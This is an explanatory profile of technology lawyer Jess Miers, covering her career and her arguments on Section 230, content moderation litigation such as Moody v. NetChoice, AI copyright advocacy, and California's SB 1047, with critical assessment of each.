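# Jess Miers: career and views on Section 230 and AI, from Santa Clara Law to Google, Chamber of Progress and law teaching

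## What is Section 230, and how did Jess Miers come to specialise in it?

Jess Miers is an American technology lawyer and former software engineer who teaches at the University of Akron School of Law in Ohio. Her field is intermediary liability, the law on when a service is legally responsible for other people's content that it carries. Most of her work concerns Section 230, a provision Congress passed in 1996 that shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. More recently she has written on generative AI, systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or other content in response to prompts.

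Her career in outline:

- Before 2018: a bachelor's degree in computer science at George Mason University in Virginia, and four years as a software engineer.
- 2018 to 2021: law school at Santa Clara University in California, with an internship at Twitter in the summer of 2019.
- From 2020: Google, at first alongside the last year of law school.
- After Google: counsel at Chamber of Progress, a trade association (an organisation that companies fund to represent their industry before lawmakers, courts and the public).
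- From 2024: the University of Akron, first as visiting assistant professor and by March 2026 as assistant professor.

Most of this sequence comes from Stanford Law School's *Jess Miers*, a speaker biography. Miers (2026) used the latest job title when signing an essay with three co-authors in *Human Problems*. The University of Akron's *From Google and Amicus Briefs to UA* (2025) incorrectly dates Miers's start at Google to after graduation in 2021. Community Signal's podcast episode *Section 230 and the Freedom to Remove Objectionable Content*, from autumn 2020, introduced Miers as a third-year student who already worked there full time.

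### Twenty-six words

Section 230 is part of the Communications Decency Act. Members of Congress Chris Cox and Ron Wyden introduced it when the commercial internet was new. Brandie Nonnecke told the Berkeley Technology Law Journal that people feared at the time that if services were liable for everything their users wrote, they would be overwhelmed by lawsuits and delete far too much.

The core of Section 230 is a single 26-word sentence, which Digiday's 2021 profile of Miers, *Meet the ‘absolutist’ with the Section 230 tattoo*, printed in full. It begins "No provider or user of an interactive computer service", which covers almost any website, app or forum and its users. None of them "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker", the people who are normally liable when a false statement damages someone's reputation. The word "another" in the final phrase, "of any information provided by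 another information content provider", limits this protection to content that comes from someone else. An information content provider is anyone responsible, in whole or in part, for creating or developing the content.

Suppose a diner falsely writes on a review site that a restaurant served rotten fish. The restaurant can sue the diner, who created the review, but Section 230 bars a claim that would treat the site as the publisher of the diner's words. If the site's staff then add a headline accusing the restaurant of poisoning people, the site can be liable for the headline because it created it, which makes it the headline's "information content provider". The site is still protected from liability for the review itself.

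Harder cases arise when a site helps shape what its users write. The standard example is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*, about a flatmate-matching site that made people answer questions about their sex, sexual orientation and children before they could use it. A federal appeals court held in 2008 that the site had helped to develop that part of the profiles and so had no protection for it, because Section 230 does not protect a site for content it is even partly responsible for developing.

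The provision also covers content moderation, meaning a service's decisions to remove, keep, rank or label what users post. Miers told Community Signal that courts mostly rely on the 26 words themselves to protect these decisions. She thought legislators kept getting this wrong, as many believed the protection for removing posts came from a second clause, which covers material that a service finds "otherwise objectionable". Since *Zeran v. America Online*, the leading early case, judges have read the 26 words to cover a publisher's usual choices about what to publish and what to remove. Miers guessed that about 90 per cent of Section 230 cases end on that ground, and described the second clause as a backstop for the rare service that helped to create a post and then took it down. The statute has never required sites to be politically neutral. Its exceptions include federal crimes and intellectual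 property claims.

This protection matters more because lawsuits are expensive. In the United States, a defendant can ask the judge to dismiss a case at the very start. The judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim. If they would not, the case ends before the two sides have to hand over documents and question each other's witnesses, which is where much of the money goes. Section 230 is very effective at securing this early dismissal. The review site has to show only that it is an online service, that the diner wrote the review, and that the restaurant wants to hold the site responsible as the review's publisher. All of this is usually clear from the restaurant's own complaint.

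Without Section 230, the site might still win, because the First Amendment protects a lot of speech and the review might turn out to be true. But someone would have to establish whether the diner had described the fish accurately. A small site with no lawyers would do better to delete the review as soon as the restaurant's letter arrived, whether or not the diner was right. Miers argued to Digiday that Section 230 makes a First Amendment defence affordable, which matters most to new and small services deciding whether to let users post at all.

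Critics reply that Section 230 predates Facebook and YouTube and now gives giant companies a protection they have not earned. Digiday added that the small firms Miers wanted to protect were already staying out of the market because of companies like Google, her employer at the time. That is a fair complaint about market power, but a start-up can also face legal costs, and repealing Section 230 would increase them.

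### From software to internet law

Miers worked in engineering before specialising in Section 230. George Mason University's *Jess Miers* describes her employer as a defence contractor in Northern Virginia. She spent four years there, some of which probably overlapped with her degree, since Digiday put her age at 25 in 2021. She was already interested in online speech at high school, where she protested against the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA), a bill that would have let internet access providers block websites, by turning up with duct tape over her mouth. Her interest in Section 230 came later, around the fight over FOSTA-SESTA, the 2018 law that cut back its protection in cases about sex trafficking.

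That autumn Miers started at Santa Clara. She told Santa Clara Law in an interview at graduation that she had gone there specifically to study internet law under Eric Goldman, a professor who had been following litigation against internet companies for well over a decade. She was one of 12 students in the first intake of the Tech Edge J.D., a programme Goldman had thought up (a J.D. is the standard American law degree).

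Norris and Michels (2021) describe the programme in *How Santa Clara Law Graduates Students With a Tech Edge*. Applicants wrote essays about technology and sat an interview. In their first semester, students had to write a career plan and get it approved. Each student got an adviser and two mentors from the profession, worked in a clinic for start-up companies and did two placements that fitted the plan. They also had to complete a list of practical tasks, such as negotiating a deal or presenting options to a business executive. Goldman reasoned that employers rely on grades because they have little other evidence, and that demonstrated skills would be better evidence.

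Norris directs the programme and Michels teaches at the school, so their account is promotional as well as descriptive. But Miers's own account supports their point about grades. She told Santa Clara Law that her first-year marks would not have won her the internships she got, and that the programme made them the least interesting thing about her application. Her mentors came from Facebook and Google, and Goldman was her adviser.

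Miers was still a first-year student when she gave her TEDxSantaClaraUniversity talk, *Section 230* (Miers, 2019), which TED dates to March 2019. She discussed what she called the "moderator's dilemma". Before 1996, a service that tried to clean up its users' posts risked being treated as their publisher. In 1991 a federal court in New York ruled for CompuServe, which did not review what it carried. In 1995 a New York state court held that Prodigy, which did screen posts, was a publisher and could be liable for them. A sensible company could therefore review nothing and leave the worst material up, or police everything and leave very little up. Under Section 230, screening posts no longer exposed a company to being treated as their publisher.

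As history, this holds up well, but the talk's other argument is weaker. According to Digiday, Miers told the audience that people angry about hateful speech do not demand changes to the First Amendment, and urged them to defend Section 230 just as fiercely. But Section 230, unlike the First Amendment, is an ordinary statute, which Congress can amend whenever it has the votes and had amended the year before.

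### The summer at Twitter

At this stage Miers still planned to become an in-house lawyer, advising a company on whatever legal questions arose. Her 2019 Twitter internship ended that plan. Santa Clara University's *The Girl With the Tech Law Tattoo* describes this in some detail.

Part of the job at Twitter was exactly what Miers wanted. She researched other countries' intermediary liability laws to help the company decide how to respond to requests from around the world to take content down. She built a framework for those responses that drew on the American approach under Section 230 and on human rights conventions. The rest was ordinary legal department work, such as advertising contracts and research on privacy cases, about which she admitted, "I'm not super-interested." In-house lawyers can't work only on the one statute they like, and Miers concluded that neither in-house work nor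 a law firm would suit her.

She took the problem to her mentors at Twitter, to the Tech Edge programme and to Goldman. They all advised her to stay in internet policy but look for a different kind of job, which American law schools call a "J.D. Advantage" position, where a law degree helps but a licence to practise is not required. She then aimed to become an expert on internet policy, and Google hired her into that kind of role. She later returned to legal practice as counsel at Chamber of Progress, where she mostly wrote court briefs about internet law and had few advertising contracts to read.

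The other lesson she reported was about length. Her boss at Twitter told her that nobody reads long memos.

At Santa Clara Law, Miers started the Internet Law Student Organization, which brought in speakers and pointed students towards careers in the field. She and George Mason University say she founded it, while Digiday says she co-founded it. Santa Clara Law's *DCHTL Student Organizations* still lists the group, which had around 200 members by late 2021. By then Miers also had "S230" tattooed on the inside of her wrist, partly in response to a joke in Goldman's syllabus that promised an automatic A to anyone who got all 26 words tattooed. Goldman advised against it because Congress might change the law.

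### Working with Goldman

Goldman taught Miers, advised her, employed her as a research assistant and later wrote with her. According to Santa Clara Law's *Eric Goldman*, he has been at the school since 2006. Before his academic career, he was general counsel of Epinions, a consumer review site, where dealing with problems like the restaurant's was more or less his job.

In slides for *The Benefits of Internet Services Enforcing Their House Rules*, a joint talk with Goldman, Miers listed what the research job had involved. Her favourite project was Goldman's 2019 essay "Why Section 230 Is Better Than the First Amendment", and her later argument to Digiday about affordable defences closely matches its title. Miers told her law school that she had published more than 25 articles on Section 230 as a student, but the slides list 25 or more publications of every kind, including op-eds and short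 essays, of which four were academic papers. She thought the short pieces reached more people.

Miers and Goldman also wrote together on other subjects. Santa Clara Law's *Content Posted in 2019* includes their paper on widening the range of people who obtain patents by relaxing the technical requirements for joining the patent bar. They published "Regulating Internet Services by Size" in May 2021, according to Goldman's CV (2025). Miers had already told Community Signal that she distrusted laws that exempt small companies, because firms near the threshold would have a reason to sell to the giants and because nobody can say whether a service like Reddit, with few staff and a huge number of users, is small.

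Goldman and Miers's main joint work, *Online Account Terminations/Content Removals and the Benefits of Internet Services* (2021), appeared in the *Journal of Free Speech Law*. They examined what happens when people sue a service for closing their account or removing their posts. Goldman had been collecting such rulings since about 2005, and the article covers 62 cases up to March 15, 2021, most of them against Facebook, YouTube or Twitter. The plaintiffs argued that the service had censored them unconstitutionally, discriminated against them or broken its contract, and often made more than one of these claims.

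The plaintiffs lost every case that reached a final outcome, about 90 per cent of them on a motion to dismiss or at a similarly early point. The article's appendix marks 58 of the 62 cases as wins for the service. Of the other four, one was still pending and three had stopped before a final judgment.

More than half the plaintiffs had no lawyer, compared with roughly a quarter in federal civil cases generally, and that must explain some of the losses. But plaintiffs with lawyers did no better. Goldman and Miers also warn that many rulings never reach the legal databases and that their collection cannot support statistically reliable conclusions, though this matters less than usual because the result is so lopsided.

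Section 230 accounted for surprisingly little of this. It succeeded as a defence in fewer than half the cases (27, according to the appendix). Services also relied on their own terms of service and on the First Amendment, including the rule that the Constitution restrains governments, not private companies. The authors concede that this casts some doubt on whether changing Section 230 would lead services to remove less, but they think the provision helps resolve lawsuits faster.

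Section 230 still matters, because the dataset leaves out lawsuits against services for failing to take something down, such as the restaurant's suit against the review site. The terms of service are not much help in that suit, because the restaurant never agreed to them.

The second half of the article considers what would happen if governments took away services' freedom to remove content. Florida and Texas were then trying to limit how services moderate. Goldman and Miers call laws of this type "must-carry" laws, under which a service would have to carry everything legal, however vile. They argue that a service cannot sort legal from illegal posts exactly, yet would be liable for mistakes in either direction. Laws are vague and differ between countries and states, moderators decide in hours without hearing from anyone, and there is no fixed point at which unpleasant messages become illegal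 harassment. They also expect advertisers to leave once spam and abuse fill a service, as they had briefly left YouTube and Facebook over much less. The service would then give up on user posts and sell professional material behind a paywall, and fewer people would get to speak than before. If a service did survive, they argue, abuse would come to seem normal both online and offline, majority speakers would crowd out minorities, and false claims would gain credibility from appearing on a trusted site.

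The objection about sorting is strong, but the one about money is a forecast. The 62 cases contain no evidence for it, because no large service had yet operated under such a law, and a federal judge had blocked Florida's before it could take effect. The closest the authors come to a real test is FetLife, a social network for people with unusual sexual interests, where loose rules on racist content drove some users of colour away. This supports the worry about minorities, but it does not show a business collapsing. The authors suggest that anyone who wants a venue open to all lawful speech could ask the government to run one, though they doubt that many people would enjoy using it.

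The article's first page includes the usual note that Miers's opinions were her own. By the time it was published, she had worked for two of the three companies that appear in it most often as defendants, as an intern at Twitter and as a policy analyst at Google, which owns YouTube.

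## What did Miers do at Google and at Chamber of Progress?

In her first job at Google, in 2020, Miers helped product teams with what Digiday calls "legal removals", in which Google removes a YouTube video or other content because of a law rather than its own rules. In spring 2021 she moved to a new policy group called Access to Information. The group advised Google on its content rules on subjects such as misinformation, elections and copyright, and explained those rules to governments.

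She later became a senior analyst in charge of Google's state and federal content policy portfolios, which included tracking new American proposals on online content. According to a speaker biography from the Federalist Society, a conservative lawyers' network, she also worked with Google's litigation teams "to influence the courts" in disputes over online speech, many of them awaiting Supreme Court review.

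### An absolutist inside the company

Digiday interviewed Miers in August 2021, a few months after she started the policy job. "Admittedly I am an absolutist when it comes to Section 230," she said. She believed that no change to the statute would solve the problems of content moderation, because they were human problems that also showed up online. She acknowledged that false claims about COVID could kill people and tear families apart, and said she had empathy for people who wanted the law changed.

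Working at Google had taught Miers how hard moderation is. The big companies "can't just nerd harder", she said. Google couldn't simply tell an algorithm to leave out misinformation about COVID, because the meaning of words keeps shifting with events. Official sources were not always reliable either, since government officials were themselves getting health facts wrong. When news was breaking, Google learned the facts at the same time as reporters on the scene.

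She concluded that if Google found this so difficult, a start-up without Google's staff and money would find it even harder, and she came to place more value on Section 230 as a protection for new services.

This is only partly convincing, because much of Google's difficulty comes from its size. A forum for tortoise keepers might get a few hundred posts a day, which one volunteer can read. Still, the volunteer will eventually miss something, and a single lawsuit over that post could shut the forum down. Another objection is that Congress could make services liable only when they had been careless, and Google's troubles are no argument against that. Miers's point about early dismissal is a better answer. Whether a service took reasonable care depends on the facts, so the forum might have to pay for a long exchange of evidence even if it won.

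Miers also suggested voluntary changes at Google. It could write clearer content policies, tell people when it removed their posts, let them appeal, and share more about how its systems deal with harmful material. That same year, Florida and Texas passed laws that would have forced large platforms, among many other things, to give users reasons for removals. Those laws led to Miers's best-known work in her next job.

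### A trade association with Google roots

Miers most likely moved from Google to Chamber of Progress in 2022. The published biographies do not give a date, but she was still at Google in August 2021 and was at Chamber by March 2023, when she wrote the article arguing that Section 230 protects ChatGPT. Her first title was Legal Advocacy Counsel, which the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, still used for an event in November 2023. Stanford Law School's biography lists two later titles, Senior Counsel and Senior Copyright Counsel, and a Chamber press release of July 1, 2024 gives her title as Legal Director. She had left by July 25.

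Chamber of Progress is a trade association that describes itself as centre-left. Its founder, Adam Kovacevich, had spent 12 years at Google. According to ITIF's *Adam Kovacevich*, he ran Google's American policy campaigns on subjects including intermediary liability, as well as its strategy during a federal antitrust investigation. The business news site PYMNTS reported that the companies behind Chamber at its launch included Amazon, Facebook, Google, Twitter and Uber, along with smaller firms such as Grubhub and Zillow. The University of Akron later put the number of partner companies at more than 30.

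At first Chamber worked mainly on legislation. In 2021 it hired Elizabeth Banker, a former Yahoo and Twitter lawyer, to extend that work into the courts. Chamber of Progress (2021) explained the hire by saying that about 100 active cases involved Section 230 or the First Amendment, and that people had filed three times as many lawsuits over removed content in the first quarter of 2021 as in all of 2017.

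Miers's main task as counsel was to write amicus briefs, which are written arguments given to a court by someone who is not a party to the case. The University of Akron compares them to expert reports because they explain how a ruling might affect people outside the case. The comparison is a little generous, since courts expect an expert witness to give an honest opinion whichever side is paying, while the cover of an amicus brief usually states which side it supports.

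### The NetChoice brief

The Florida and Texas laws were "must-carry" laws, the kind Goldman and Miers had criticised in their 2021 article. The Congressional Research Service's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), a briefing for members of Congress, describes both. Florida's law barred large services from banning political candidates, making posts by candidates and news organisations less visible, or changing their own rules more than once every 30 days. The Texas law applied to social media platforms with more than 50 million monthly users in the United States. With some exceptions, it prohibited them from removing, demoting or otherwise restricting posts because of their viewpoint.

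Two trade associations, NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), sued Florida and Texas. Trial judges blocked both states' laws, but the appeals courts disagreed with each other. The court in the Florida case held that the state was interfering with editorial judgement, which the First Amendment protects. The court in the Texas case held that content moderation is not speech. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the two cases together.

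Chamber and 11 other organisations filed their brief on December 7, 2023. The signatories included industry groups such as TechNet, but also the digital rights group Access Now, LGBT Tech and Stop Child Predators. Stanford credits Miers with writing the brief. The cover of Chamber of Progress (2023) also names four lawyers from the firm Hogan Lovells, one of them as lead counsel, so she and the lawyers probably worked on it together.

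The first half is about the Constitution. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Supreme Court gave online speech the same strong protection as print. Broadcasters get less, partly because the airwaves have room for only so many stations, a limit that does not apply to websites. The signatories compared a website with a newspaper, which a state cannot order to print a politician's reply. They argued that LinkedIn's insistence on a professional tone and YouTube's separate service with stricter standards for children are editorial choices, and that a state which overrides such choices is forcing a private company to speak. To support the comparison, Miers and the other signatories referred the Supreme Court to her own 2021 article with Goldman.

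In the second half, the signatories predicted what would happen if the laws took effect. They listed six lawsuits that services had won, including one by a user whose videos accused "prominent Jewish families" of controlling the world and another by someone Twitter had suspended for hateful posts about LGBTQ people. They warned that such plaintiffs might start to win under the new laws. A site that allowed posts condemning terrorism might also have to accept posts supporting it, and might ban the subject altogether.

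They also repeated the 2021 forecast that advertisers would leave. Advertisers were abandoning X, formerly Twitter, and the brief cited a news report that this could cost the company up to $75 million. Advertisers did walk away, but X went on carrying users' posts. Its advertisers could also take their money to other platforms, which would be harder if every large platform had to carry the same material. The brief's other example is a change in the law. After FOSTA-SESTA cut back Section 230 in 2018, websites closed whole sections, even for legal speech, to avoid liability.

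The weakest part is the warning that states would impose contradictory rules. The signatories contrast the Texas ban on viewpoint-based removals with a New York law about hate speech. But by their own description, the New York law required sites to adopt a policy on hate speech, not to delete it.

### What the Supreme Court decided

On July 1, 2024, the Supreme Court set aside both appeals court decisions and sent the cases back. NetChoice and CCIA had brought "facial" challenges, which attack a law as a whole instead of its use against a particular service. To win, they had to show that a substantial number of the law's applications were unconstitutional relative to its legitimate ones. Nobody had made that comparison, and everyone had argued about Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage, though the laws might also cover direct messages, online marketplaces or payment services.

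The majority in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024) still gave the lower courts some firm guidance. It found that platforms make protected editorial choices when they select and rank posts for their main feeds, and that Texas could not interfere just to correct the balance of opinion. This matches the first half of Chamber's brief, but dozens of other organisations and individuals also filed briefs, and the court relied on earlier cases about newspapers, cable operators and a parade. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by two colleagues, dismissed the guidance as "nonbinding dicta", meaning remarks unnecessary to the decision that later courts need not follow.

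Miers gave two rather different accounts of the result that month. On the day of the ruling, Chamber of Progress' *SCOTUS says content moderation protected by First Amendment* (2024) quoted her saying the decision "squashes the common carrier theory of social media regulation once and for all". Under that theory, a state can require a platform to serve everyone, like a telephone company. Just over three weeks later, after leaving Chamber, she called the decision "perhaps anticlimactic" and pointed out that the court still had not settled the constitutional challenge.

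The second account is more accurate. According to CCIA's *Litigation to Protect Online Speech*, the Texas case went back to the trial court in November 2024. In August 2025, four years after the first complaint, the two sides were still preparing arguments about what the Texas law covers.

### Why companies leave the lawsuits to others

Miers gave a second account in a July 25, 2024 Techdirt essay, *The Messy Reality Behind Trying To Protect The Internet From Terrible Laws*. She wanted to explain why trade associations had fought these cases when the laws targeted some of the world's richest companies.

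Part of her answer is that states were introducing so many technology bills that companies concentrated on the ones that affected their own products. A lawsuit is slow and expensive and usually needs approval from senior executives, so each company has a reason to wait for another to sue. If the company with the most to lose decides that obeying the law is cheaper, nobody may sue. Small companies could never afford to, and Miers suggested that some large ones might welcome their rivals' trouble.

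Suing also has political drawbacks. A company that challenges a state's law may lose access to the private meetings where legislators work out the next one. If the law is supposed to protect children, the company will look bad for opposing it, even where experts think the law would do harm.

An association can take only some of this pressure off its members. To bring a case, it has to show that the law would harm them, and courts increasingly want member companies to say so in public declarations. A company that signs one gives the state an opening to demand its internal documents. Journalists also often report the association's case as the companies' own lawsuit.

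Amicus briefs are expensive too. Miers put the cost of one at $20,000 to $50,000 or more, depending on the firm that writes it and how thorough it has to be. Recruiting other groups to sign adds to the cost. Filing at all three levels of the federal courts would therefore cost $60,000 to $150,000 for a single case. This helps explain why wealthy companies have so much influence over which arguments judges read, although Miers presented the cost mainly as a burden on the organisations that write the briefs.

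Finally, she argued that winning can backfire, because legislators learn from each ruling how to write a law that is harder to challenge. After the NetChoice decision, a state could write a long, convoluted law and leave its opponents to explain how every requirement affects every service. Miers concluded that litigation was an unreliable defence and that people should oppose bad bills as soon as they appear. Her argument is persuasive on cost and delay, but it slightly understates what the lawsuits achieved. The Texas and Florida cases had produced no final ruling, but early court orders had kept the states from enforcing the main restrictions.

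### Generate and Create

Miers also worked on copyright at Chamber. Stanford says she helped build and lead "Generate and Create", a campaign to defend the use of copyrighted works in training generative AI. Cho (2024), in *Big Tech Launches Campaign to Defend AI Use*, reported its launch on June 6, 2024. Miers had left Chamber by July 25, so she could have worked on the campaign for only a few weeks after the launch.

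Section 230 does not cover intellectual property claims, so the campaign relied on fair use, the doctrine that permits some uses of copyrighted work without the owner's permission. Its statement of principles, published by Chamber of Progress, describes generative AI as a net benefit to creativity that makes art easier to produce. The statement supports copyright for works made with meaningful human involvement and opposes extending it to styles or ideas. It also compares generative AI with the way artists have always responded to earlier art.

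That comparison leaves out copying. A company normally has to copy works to train a model on them, whereas an art student can look at a thousand paintings without copying any. Whether that copying is fair use is a central question in the lawsuits. *Chamber of Progress*, a post on the copyright blog The Illusion of More, called the campaign's case worn-out rhetoric and said it was weaker for AI than it had been for online platforms. Disconnect, a technology critic's blog, noted that Chamber represents companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google.

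Chamber continued to work on AI copyright after Miers left. In October 2025, *‘Progressive’ Tech Group Asks Trump to Block AI Copyright Cases* (Dayen, 2025) reported that Chamber had urged the Trump administration to intervene in lawsuits by authors and publishers. Miers had left more than a year earlier, so the request is weak evidence of her own views.

### The conflict-of-interest objection

For about four years, Miers worked first for Google and then for Chamber of Progress, an association that Google helped to fund. Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* explains why such arrangements bother critics. It concerns *Gonzalez v. Google*, a Supreme Court case about whether Section 230 covers YouTube's recommendations. Google's top lawyer had pointed to a wide range of experts and organisations that recognised the law's importance, without mentioning that Google funded many of them.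 Chamber of Progress was one of the Google-backed groups that filed briefs supporting the company.

The NetChoice brief has a similar problem. A footnote states that only the signatories and their lawyers paid for it, and in the Techdirt essay Miers described those who write amicus briefs as "wholly independent from the litigants". This is right in the formal sense, but the footnote does not disclose that Facebook and YouTube were members of the associations that brought the case, or that Facebook and Google also backed Chamber.

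Miers has responded to such criticism twice. In 2021 she told Digiday that people could see her as a "shill" for the platforms, which made it harder to get her views accepted. She said she had joined a company, at least for the time being, to learn how things worked, and that she tried to listen to critics and pass on what they said to Google. In the 2024 essay she wrote that Chamber's partner companies have no vote or veto over its decisions, which made it relatively independent. Chamber says the same in its press releases, and adds that it keeps to its principles when partners disagree.

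The first reply is candid, but admitting to a conflict does not remove it. The second addresses the worry that Google or Meta could order Chamber to take a position or block one it disliked, but not the influence of their funding. A company without a vote can still stop paying, and the staff of any association know roughly what its funders want. An example of Chamber opposing its largest backers on something that mattered to them would be better evidence, but Miers did not offer one. A reader commenting under the essay complained similarly that groups like Chamber defend users' speech while fighting antitrust measures that would help the same users.

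There is better evidence that Miers's opinions were her own. She protested against SOPA at school and defended Section 230 on stage in 2019, before either employer had paid her. In June 2025, when she was teaching law, she called the technology industry's support for the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a federal law on intimate images, "shortsighted". But her sharper criticism of the industry seems to date from after she left it. While at Google she had offered only mild suggestions, and the remark about large companies enjoying their rivals' trouble appeared after she left Chamber.

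The conflict of interest matters less for the NetChoice brief's constitutional argument, which anyone can check against the cases it cites, than for Miers's descriptions of what goes on inside technology companies. Those are harder to check, and although her employment gives her first-hand knowledge, it may also bias her account.

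## How did Miers move into law teaching, and what has she written there?

Miers moved to the University of Akron in July 2024, and by the end of that month she was signing articles from there.

Miers started as a visiting assistant professor at the University of Akron, and the *School of Law Faculty Directory* still listed her as one in March 2025. Her Techdirt byline had dropped the word "visiting" by June 17, and the directory had dropped it by September. Two of her colleagues made the same change between those two versions of the directory, so the school was probably making several such appointments at once. The publisher of the podcast *Scaling Laws* still billed her as visiting that September, when she discussed AI and children's mental health (Rozenshtein, DiResta and Miers, 2025), and so did a Stanford speaker page in 2026. She signed an article as assistant professor in March 2026,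 but it is unconfirmed whether she still held the post at the end of that year.

Before joining the University of Akron, Miers had taught Santa Clara's course on AI and the law. Her Federalist Society biography also lists her as an industry mentor for the Tech Edge programme. At Akron she joined the intellectual property faculty, according to the university's *Akron Law Magazine* (2025). The local radio station WAKR, which interviewed her in 2025, says she teaches classes on legal issues in technology. The university lists online speech, Section 230, content moderation, intellectual property and cybercrime as subjects she has taught, but doesn't say which of them she teaches at Akron.

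Miers helps students publish in trade publications and law journals and find placements that lead to the jobs they want, much as Tech Edge did for her. Two of them wrote Techdirt articles with her in the summer of 2025. Elizabeth Grossman, then a first-year student, reported on a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) workshop where speakers had argued from contract law that app stores must find out which users are children, because children cannot make contracts. Grossman replied that minors can make contracts, though they can back out of some of them, and that relabelling an age check does not get it past the First Amendment. Miers added that age checks are an odd way to protect children's privacy, because they require collecting identity documents or biometric data. Ten days later the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites, which weakened the article's constitutional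 argument more than Miers's point about privacy, though the Court did not rely on the contract theory.

### SB 1047

Miers made her fullest statement on regulating the most capable AI models in the Techdirt article *SB 1047* in September 2024. California's legislature had just passed SB 1047, and Governor Gavin Newsom had until the end of the month to sign or veto it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* describes the bill as an attempt to set guardrails for the most powerful models to avoid the catastrophes experts had warned about.

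The bill applied to "covered models". In Miers's summary, a model trained before 2027 was covered if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. Its developer would have had to write a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down completely, review the protocol every year, hire an outside auditor from 2026, and publish a redacted copy of the protocol. The developer would also have had to take "reasonable care" to prevent disasters, a phrase Miers expected to create years of work for lawyers. Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, notes that legislators had changed the bill many times, so some of these details may come from earlier drafts.

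Her best objection is to the audits. Miers argued that red teaming, in which an AI company's staff attack their own model to find its weaknesses, works when people can be frank, and that a developer who expects the state's attorney general to read about every flaw has a reason to look less hard. Any inspection regime has this drawback. But the safety protocol had to include testing procedures, so a developer who stopped looking would have risked breaking the law.

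She also objected to liability for modified models. Start-ups often fine-tune a large company's model, training it a little further for a particular job. Miers said the bill would hold the original developer responsible for what others did with its model, and that Google, Meta and OpenAI would respond by forbidding modifications. She compared this to the position of online platforms, and her argument is essentially the one for Section 230. It applies only partly to AI, because a review site merely carries a diner's review, whereas an AI developer built the model that turns out to be dangerous.

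Her third objection was that limits on developing and releasing AI models might violate the First Amendment. She inferred this from *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a case about export controls on encryption software in which the courts treated computer code as speech. Her argument might work against a ban on publishing a model, but it is much less clear that a duty to test one restricts anybody's speech.

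To show how much depends on modified models, Miers cited BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, which she wrongly called "a covered model under SB 1047". Her own essay puts GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, at around 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the bill's threshold, and BERT was far smaller. BERT also cost far less than $100 million to train. The bill would not have applied to a start-up that adapted it to sort customer reviews. GPT-3, her other example, also fell outside the bill, and by her own account so did GPT-4.

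Her prediction that start-ups would cross the threshold within five to ten years has a similar problem. She expected computing power to get cheaper, but a model had to meet both conditions, and cheaper computing makes a model less likely to cost $100 million.

Supporters thought the bill was modest. An analysis for the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called its requirements "not onerous", since they affected only models that cost over $100 million in computing power to train. In *In Support of SB 1047*, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had worked at OpenAI, listed its backers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known AI researchers. The AI developer Anthropic had decided that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) objected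 that opponents repeatedly misdescribed the bill, including which developers it covered, which is the kind of mistake made in the BERT example.

The deeper disagreement is about catastrophe. The Assembly analysis treated it as a serious possibility that people could lose control of AI systems and that this could end in human extinction. Miers mentioned that the bill was mainly about cyberattacks and mass casualties. She did not say how likely she thought these were or what California should do about them instead, which is a large gap for anyone who thinks the danger is real.

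Miers had also worked on the bill before she reached Akron. Chamber of Progress opposed it, and its *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* cites an analysis she wrote as the group's legal counsel. Chamber complained that the bill burdened original models, which start-ups depend on, and spared modified ones, which large companies prefer. In September Miers wrote instead that large companies train the original models and start-ups modify them. Her later description is more plausible, and changes to the bill may explain part of the difference, but in both versions the bill hurt start-ups. Her byline mentioned Akron and not Chamber. A reader commenting under the essay said she was "still in her Lobbyist Mode".

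Newsom vetoed the bill at the end of September. Mowshowitz lamented the decision in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047* and said most of the bill had amounted to having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it.

### Defending websites against the government

In December 2024 Miers contributed to an amicus brief in *TikTok v. Garland*, a challenge to a federal law that would ban TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. According to the University of Akron, the brief argued that the ban was unconstitutional and likened TikTok to a "modern-day public square". The phrase is surprising because that July Miers had dismissed the "digital public square" as a concept with neither legal precision nor technological reality. She could reply that she had been criticising people who wanted to force platforms to carry speech, while the brief opposed a government that wanted to shut a platform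 down. Even so, people seem to use the metaphor to support either position. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025.

In March 2025 Miers warned Democrats against helping Republicans repeal Section 230, because she thought repeal would help the Trump administration silence its critics. Many Democrats hoped it would make services remove more hate speech and conspiracy theories. Miers had long argued that Section 230 makes it affordable to defend a website's choices about what to publish, and she added that advocacy groups can therefore do it for free. A full First Amendment defence can take years and cost six or seven figures, which means hiring a large law firm. In early 2025 the administration was punishing large firms that had represented its opponents, and Miers wrote that some were already backing away from such clients. She argued that a website that removed the president's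 posts might therefore find nobody to defend it, and that its owners would start moderating the way the government wanted.

Her point about lawyers was new and is a good one. Her 2021 article with Goldman complicates the rest of her argument. Many of the early wins in the article must have come on grounds other than Section 230, so those grounds cannot always be slow and expensive. Her argument is stronger for lawsuits over posts that a service leaves up.

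Miers also called Section 230 "authoritarian-proof", which is too strong. The law does not protect against federal criminal charges or stop a president from threatening a company's government contracts.

The courts can weaken it as well. In *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), decided on August 10, three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, considered what happens when a trial judge refuses to dismiss a case under Section 230. More than 3,000 lawsuits are behind the case, according to Insurance Journal's *Appeals Court* (2026). The plaintiffs say that Meta, TikTok and other companies designed their products to be addictive to young people. The trial judge had found that Section 230 barred only some of the claims, and Meta wanted to appeal at once.

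American courts normally allow one appeal, at the end of a case. They make an exception for some orders that an appeal at the end could not put right. The usual example is an order denying "immunity from suit", a right not to face a lawsuit at all, which is lost once a trial has taken place. Meta argued that Section 230 grants such a right. The judges held that it provides only a defence to liability, which an appeal after the trial can restore if it was wrongly denied.

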